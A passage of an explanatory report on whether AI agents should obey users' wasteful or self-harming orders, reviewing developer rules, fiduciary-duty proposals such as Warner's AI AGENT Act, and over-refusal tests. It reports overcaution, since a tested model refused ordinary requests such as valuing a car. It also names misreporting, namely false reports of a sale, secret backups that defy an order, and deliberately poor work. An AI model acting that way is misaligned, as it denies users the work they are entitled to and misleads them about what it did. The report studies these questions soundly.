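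Milli and colleagues also suggested a way to detect a faulty model. At first the robot knows little about the person beyond his orders, so it should nearly always follow them. A robot that disobeys early on probably has a faulty model. Overall, they recommended that robots sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

This is an old result about simplified robots. Today's AI agents know far more about people in general, but they may still know little about the person giving the order. A novelist who wants to delete a book because it describes his sister's illness may never have mentioned her to his agent. Unlike the robot in the 2017 model, a modern agent can also ask a question, which gives the user a chance to catch his own mistake without requiring the agent to guess his reasons correctly.

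### The developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run many of today's agents, each publish rules for when a model should follow a user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists safety and respect for users' freedom among the aims of the company's rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on how a model should handle unwise requests. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that thinks a conversation is heading against the user's long-term goals should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to act like a good professional, who points out that a plan looks mistaken but accepts the client's final choice.

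Anthropic also wants Claude to care about a user's long-term wellbeing, which could be a reason to refuse a wasteful request. But if someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only himself, Anthropic says Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. It would be strange for Claude to help with a dangerous mountain climb on that basis and then refuse a useless $1,000 purchase.

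The companies differ more in how they limit refusals. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, it said that the "Stay in bounds" section was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. Anthropic mostly relies on the model's judgement and reserves absolute prohibitions, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour, such as those involving weapons capable of mass casualties. None concerns a user's own savings or manuscripts.

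Anthropic argues that models can apply rules badly in situations nobody foresaw, but accepts that rules can make a model's conduct more "predictable, transparent, and testable". Those advantages seem to matter more than the risk when the waste affects only the user. He can check a complete list of reasons for refusal to confirm that wasting his own money isn't on it, which he can't do with a model's judgement about what is good for him. Courts also use judgement when they decide what is capricious, but they explain each decision in public and allow appeals.

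Both companies call for more care with irreversible actions. OpenAI wants models to keep unexpected side effects small and to prefer reversible methods, such as backing up a file before changing it. This is good practice for an edit, but a secret backup would defeat an order to destroy every copy.

The constitution also covers how Claude should refuse. Claude may help with part of a task or suggest a safer way to the same goal, but it shouldn't do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks for it. It must be open about declining and mustn't present deliberately poor work as its best, which rules out the last response in the table. Claude need not always explain why it has refused, but even when an operator restricts it, it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. When Claude refuses a wasteful order, it seems to have little reason to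 withhold the explanation, which is unlikely to help anyone cause harm.

These documents record what the companies intend. They don't show how often the models comply, and each company can rewrite its own rules.

### Proposals for fiduciary duties

Some proposals would replace these voluntary rules with legal duties. Most respond to the danger that an agent will secretly serve an advertiser or a platform instead of its user. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, hopes that truly independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure people into choices. Rules against disloyal agents can also affect how a loyal agent handles a wasteful order.

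The most detailed proposal is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office. It would let people use AI agents on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and would require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Warner wrote in the announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve".

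Section 3(g) of the draft forbids an agent to manage a user's purchases or financial accounts in any way that does any of the following:

- It benefits the agent to the user's detriment.
- It will result in "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user".
- It is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive these duties. The ban on waivers makes sense for the first duty, because companies would otherwise bury a waiver in their terms. But it creates a problem when the user himself orders the harm. Suppose he tells his agent to spend $1,000 on something useless and confirms that he means it. If losing the $1,000 counts as foreseeable harm, the agent breaks the second duty by obeying, despite his confirmation. If the agent does nothing, it arguably breaks none of the three duties, because an agent that makes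 no purchase isn't managing his purchases.

A provider that wanted to avoid penalties would therefore have a reason to refuse, especially as the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. The provider's position is close to that of the trustee told to throw $1,000 into the sea. Agency law, by contrast, would let the user's informed consent excuse the breach.

A better reading of the draft is possible because it doesn't define harm. The FTC or a court could hold that a loss the user knowingly accepts isn't harm to him. The duty to follow directions also suggests that Warner's office wanted users to stay in charge. But it would be safer to say so explicitly. Otherwise the draft leads to an absurd result. Its definition of a provider includes a person who runs an agent for himself, so he would have to take reasonable measures to stop his own software from following his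 own harmful orders.

Other parts of the draft would help after a refusal. An agent would have to record its actions in real time and show the records to the user on request, which would make it much harder for the agent to report a sale that never happened. Users could also complain to the FTC, which could remove a provider from the register. A complaint would be slower and less direct than an appeal about one order, but it would involve someone outside the company.

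Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the introduced version still combines duties to avoid foreseeable harm and to follow the user's instructions, and still forbids waivers. The firm adds that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent acts without authority, such as when a user asks it to "book a good hotel in New York" and it makes a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

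Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, confronts the conflict between welfare and choice more openly. He argues that chatbots designed to seem like trusted advisers should be "digital fiduciaries" that act in the user's best interests, as lawyers and doctors must. One objection is that such a chatbot would refuse to help a user who asks for the best vape, because vaping is bad for him. Erickson answers that a fiduciary could refuse "egregious" acts, such as illegal or highly unethical ones, and still give information that might harm the user. It would warn him about the risks without acting as a moral authority.

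For harder cases, Erickson suggests asking whether a harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on the user alone or on others too. The useless purchase is an easy case by these tests, since the loss is modest and entirely the user's. The manuscript is harder because the loss is sudden and severe, though it may fall only on the novelist. Erickson leaves such cases to careful deliberation in context. That is reasonable for a short paper, but he doesn't say who deliberates. His vape example also concerns information, and an agent that buys the vape does more than inform. Still, if the user may learn which vape is best and buy it himself, very little changes when the agent places the order.

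Lange would place four duties on developers: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Obedience isn't among them, but he does want developers to tell users about material changes to a system, which would presumably include a new policy of refusing certain orders. The policy brief on loyalty from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) would also classify both the developers and the deployers of agents as fiduciaries. Its duty to serve users' best interests applies "within the scope of the delegated task", which is a sensible limit. An agent hired to sell shares would have to sell them honestly and well, but wouldn't have to decide whether its user should own shares.

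Some legal scholars reply that an AI agent can't fulfil duties of this kind, because it has nothing to lose by breaching them and its loyalty is divided among the companies that shape its behaviour. If so, calling it a fiduciary may do harm by encouraging people to rely on it as they would on a lawyer.

This objection is strong against duties imposed on the software, and Warner's draft is open to it because it words the duties as the agent's own. It is weaker against duties on the companies, which can exercise judgement and have money and reputations to lose. But a company can't consider each user's best interests as a family lawyer can, because it has to set general rules in advance. Duties to keep honest records, disclose conflicts and report refusals therefore suit a company better than a duty to know what is good for each of its millions of users.

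Companies could also accept such duties by contract. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that no company had accepted defined duties of loyalty, care or obedience. He notes that law firms' software suppliers often accept limited duties as a client's agent, because lawyers need this to keep clients' secrets privileged. The AI companies' terms are therefore a commercial choice, and a business that builds its own agent on one of these models could choose differently.

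### Tests of obedience and over-refusal

Greenwood also tested whether a model would follow such a contract. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a list of duties and authorisations, including a limit of $200 per purchase and some approved sellers, and then presented it with 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and seven involving businesses. Automatic checks scored whether it met particular duties, and another AI model judged whether each reply as a whole matched the expected one.

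In all 47 scenarios, the model passed the check for offering a chance to confirm or correct a transaction. But replies also passed when there was nothing to confirm, including a refusal to recommend a restaurant, so a model that refused every request might have scored just as well.

On the overall judgement, the model passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood classifies all seven failures as over-refusals. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model answered that it could only carry out transactions with particular sellers. It gave the hungry user much the same reason for not suggesting a restaurant. It apparently applied the limit on its purchases to conversation as well.

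Other failures are less clear. In one scenario, a user asked for a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank, and the model refused on privacy grounds. Greenwood expected it to prepare the report carefully, but many people would agree with the refusal. The test also covers only one small model, already old by April 2026, and it judged written replies rather than actions with real tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Still, the pattern is a useful warning for anyone drafting fiduciary duties, because a model given a long list of ways to betray its user may default to doing nothing as the safest option. Greenwood recommends including an explicit duty to act, with examples of tasks the agent should simply carry out.

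Developers' own tests show much less over-refusal. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused well under 1 percent of harmless requests. But such tests mostly use harmless questions that sound dangerous. An order to waste $1,000 doesn't sound dangerous, so a model could pass these tests and still refuse to make the purchase.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring respect for a user's decisions. It scores AI assistants on six ways of supporting people's control over their own lives, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding attempts to change the user's values. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the ranking may have changed.

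Researchers could easily build a direct test of the settlor rule. They could give an agent a lawful order that wastes only the user's own property, have a simulated user confirm it after a full warning, and compare the agent's report with what it did. They would need to count open refusals separately from false reports of success, because a user can work around an open refusal but may never discover a false report.
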